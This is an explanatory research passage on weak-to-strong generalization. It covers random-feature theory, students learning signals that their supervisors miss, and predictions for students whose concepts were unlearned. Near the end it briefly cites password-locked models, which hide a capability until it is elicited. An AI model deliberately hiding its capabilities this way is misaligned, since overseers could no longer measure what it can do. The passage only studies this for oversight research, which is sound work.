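Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, worked out how large this gain can be. Their supervisor trains on correct labels until its only remaining errors come from having too few neurons. The student is infinitely wide, starts with an output of zero and learns the supervisor's function one component at a time:

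student after time t = Σ (1 − e^(−ψᵢt)) · cᵢ · eᵢ(x)

The eᵢ are basic patterns that combine to form any function the network can learn, cᵢ is the amount of eᵢ in the supervisor's function, and ψᵢ is the speed at which the student learns it. Simple patterns have large ψᵢ, so the student learns them first. If the true function is one fairly simple pattern, most of the supervisor's error consists of small amounts of many complicated ones. A student that stops training early has learned the simple pattern but few of the complicated ones.

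For example, suppose the supervisor's squared error is 0.1, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. By Oliveira and Paquette's formulas, 0.01 of this comes from getting the amount of the true pattern wrong and 0.09 comes from other patterns. Early stopping can remove most of the 0.09, but the student keeps the 0.01. In general, the student's error cannot fall below the square of the supervisor's. Without early stopping, the student eventually reproduces the supervisor exactly. The results for the standard ReLU network assume that real networks behave like a mathematical approximation, which closely matched Oliveira and Paquette's simulations.

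This limit applies to a student that starts from zero. A student that starts near the truth could do better, so pretraining might add to the gain. The gain disappears if the supervisor is too narrow to learn the pattern, because its error is then close to 1, and so is the square of that error. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* (2026) finds that weak-to-strong training can change how quickly test error falls with scale in networks of this kind.

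In these examples, the student can remove errors, but its features are either fixed or random. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, show how a student can learn a feature that its supervisor cannot represent. Each of their data points contains random noise and an easy signal, a hard signal, or both. In a picture of a dog, the face might be the easy signal and the tail the hard one. The hard signal can appear with either a plus or a minus sign, so the supervisor, which is linear, can only guess when the easy signal is missing. The student is a two-layer network with random initial weights, and it can respond to both signs.

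The gain depends on examples that contain both the easy and the hard signal. The supervisor labels them correctly because of the easy signal, and those correct labels let the student learn the hard one. The student can then classify examples that contain only the hard signal, on which the supervisor performs at chance. Neither model had learned the hard signal beforehand.

In a simulation, 40% of examples had only the easy signal, 30% had only the hard one and 30% had both. The supervisor's accuracy was 85.1%, about what it would score by guessing on the hard-only examples and getting the rest right. A student trained on 75 weak labels memorized them and stayed close to the supervisor's accuracy. A student trained on 2,000 outperformed the supervisor. One trained on 20,000 became almost perfect early in training but got worse as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

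Oh and colleagues also tested pairs of handwritten digits, with some digits dimmed to 2% of their brightness to make them hard. The task was to say whether both digits were odd or both were even. With 1,000 weak labels, the student scored 88.3% and the supervisor 85.9%. The student scored below the supervisor with 500 labels and only 0.7 points above it with 2,500. Scores varied by one to four points between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the rise and fall in the student's gain matches the theory.

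### Why both can be true

These results contradict the claim that pretraining is always necessary, but not the theorem in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which covers only concepts with no simple trend and a number of examples proportional to d. In the work by Oh and colleagues, the hard signal is a fixed pattern that recurs in many examples, so a randomly initialized network can learn it. In the work by Oliveira and Paquette, the student's wide random layer already contains the patterns it needs, and the training data is unlimited. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* acknowledges results of this kind and argues that pretraining is what makes the gain reliable in large language models. Its checkpoint study does not settle this, because it could not isolate the effect of one missing concept.

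One of Moniri and Hassani's formulas contains both sources of gain. They return to ridge regression but give the student a pretrained feature whose alignment with the target is ζ, between 0 and 1. With large amounts of data and many input features, the difference in test error approaches:

student's error − supervisor's error = Δ − ζ² · B

Δ is what the difference would be without the pretrained feature, and B, which is never negative, sets how much the feature can help. The student outperforms the supervisor when the difference is negative. If the supervisor is badly regularized, Δ can be negative, and the student then does better even at ζ = 0. If the supervisor has the best penalty, Δ cannot be negative, and the student can do better only with the feature's help. In simulations with such a supervisor, students did better at some settings when ζ was large enough, but never when it was small.

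Because the feature's benefit scales with ζ², only a quarter of it would remain if unlearning halved ζ and changed nothing else. If Δ is above zero, this could turn a clear gain into a loss even though the student still had half the alignment. A student's failure to outperform its supervisor is therefore weak evidence that unlearning removed the concept completely.

### Complementary knowledge

Evidence from language models suggests that students use both their own knowledge and the supervisor's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* paired each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion) on 15 language tasks, for a total of 180 training runs.

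| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1 |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5 |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3 |
| Estimated ceiling if the two models' knowledge were combined | 89.2 |

The usual strong ceiling of 86.3% leaves out knowledge that is in the supervisor but not in the student. Including it raises the estimated ceiling by 2.9 points, so PGR as usually defined can overstate how much of the possible improvement a student has achieved.

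The researchers also measured how similar the two models were, counting only agreement beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Students improved more when they differed more from their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Much of this correlation reflected the accuracy gap between the two models. Controlling for that gap weakened it to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. The correlation does not show that making a student less similar to its supervisor would cause the student to improve more.

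The sharpest comparison uses test questions on which the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels disagreed. Where the supervisor was wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time, which the paper attributes to elicitation. Where the supervisor was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time, which the paper attributes to complementary knowledge. The second attribution is less secure because guessing on a two-way question would give 50%, and another copy of the student could answer some of these questions correctly just because its training went a little differently.

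An unlearned student would almost certainly seem to gain more complementary knowledge, because unlearning leaves it unable to answer some questions that the supervisor can. Relearning those answers can only bring it up to the supervisor's level. To exceed that level with no relevant knowledge of its own, the student has to generalize from the supervisor's correct labels, as in the work by Oh and colleagues, or filter out the supervisor's errors, as in the random feature networks.

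### Predictions for three kinds of student

Together, the theories suggest that the result depends on how much of the concept survived unlearning. This is an inference from simplified models, and it assumes that the student's general abilities are intact.

| State of the concept | Likely result with weak labels | Labels needed | Ceiling with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | a clear gain over the supervisor, which long training may erode | few | close to the original student's |
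| Partly removed | anything from a clear gain to none | more | lower if correct labels are also scarce |
| Absent | a gain only if the student can generalize from the correct labels or filter out the errors | probably the most | could be near chance for a hard concept |

A suppressed concept is hard to represent in a model with a single direction, because a student in such a model cannot encode the target without using it. The ridge regression model with a pretrained feature fits better, because the feature can be fully aligned with the target while the weights that turn it into an answer still have to be learned. The student only has to learn those weights from the weak labels, so it should improve quickly. The password-locked models fit this prediction in that they often recovered from very few good demonstrations, though they recovered less from poor ones.

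If unlearning removes only part of the concept, the outcome depends on what is left. A student that lost the exact direction but kept the right subspace could relearn the concept with a moderate amount of training, while one with a weakened feature might no longer beat a good supervisor. Testing students at several strengths of unlearning would show whether the gain shrinks gradually or disappears at a threshold.

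If the concept is absent, the choice of training questions should matter much more. In the model by Oh and colleagues, the student learns the hard signal from examples that also contain the easy one. Removing these overlapping examples from the weakly labeled set should eliminate the gain for a student that never had the concept, but reduce it much less for one that only needs to regain access to it. A researcher could test this by training both the unlearned student and the never-exposed control on two sets of weak labels, one with the overlapping examples and one without. The two sets would need the same size and label accuracy, because removing examples that the supervisor labels correctly would otherwise lower the set's accuracy. Overlapping examples would be hard to find in real text, because the researcher would have to know which cues the supervisor uses and which it misses.
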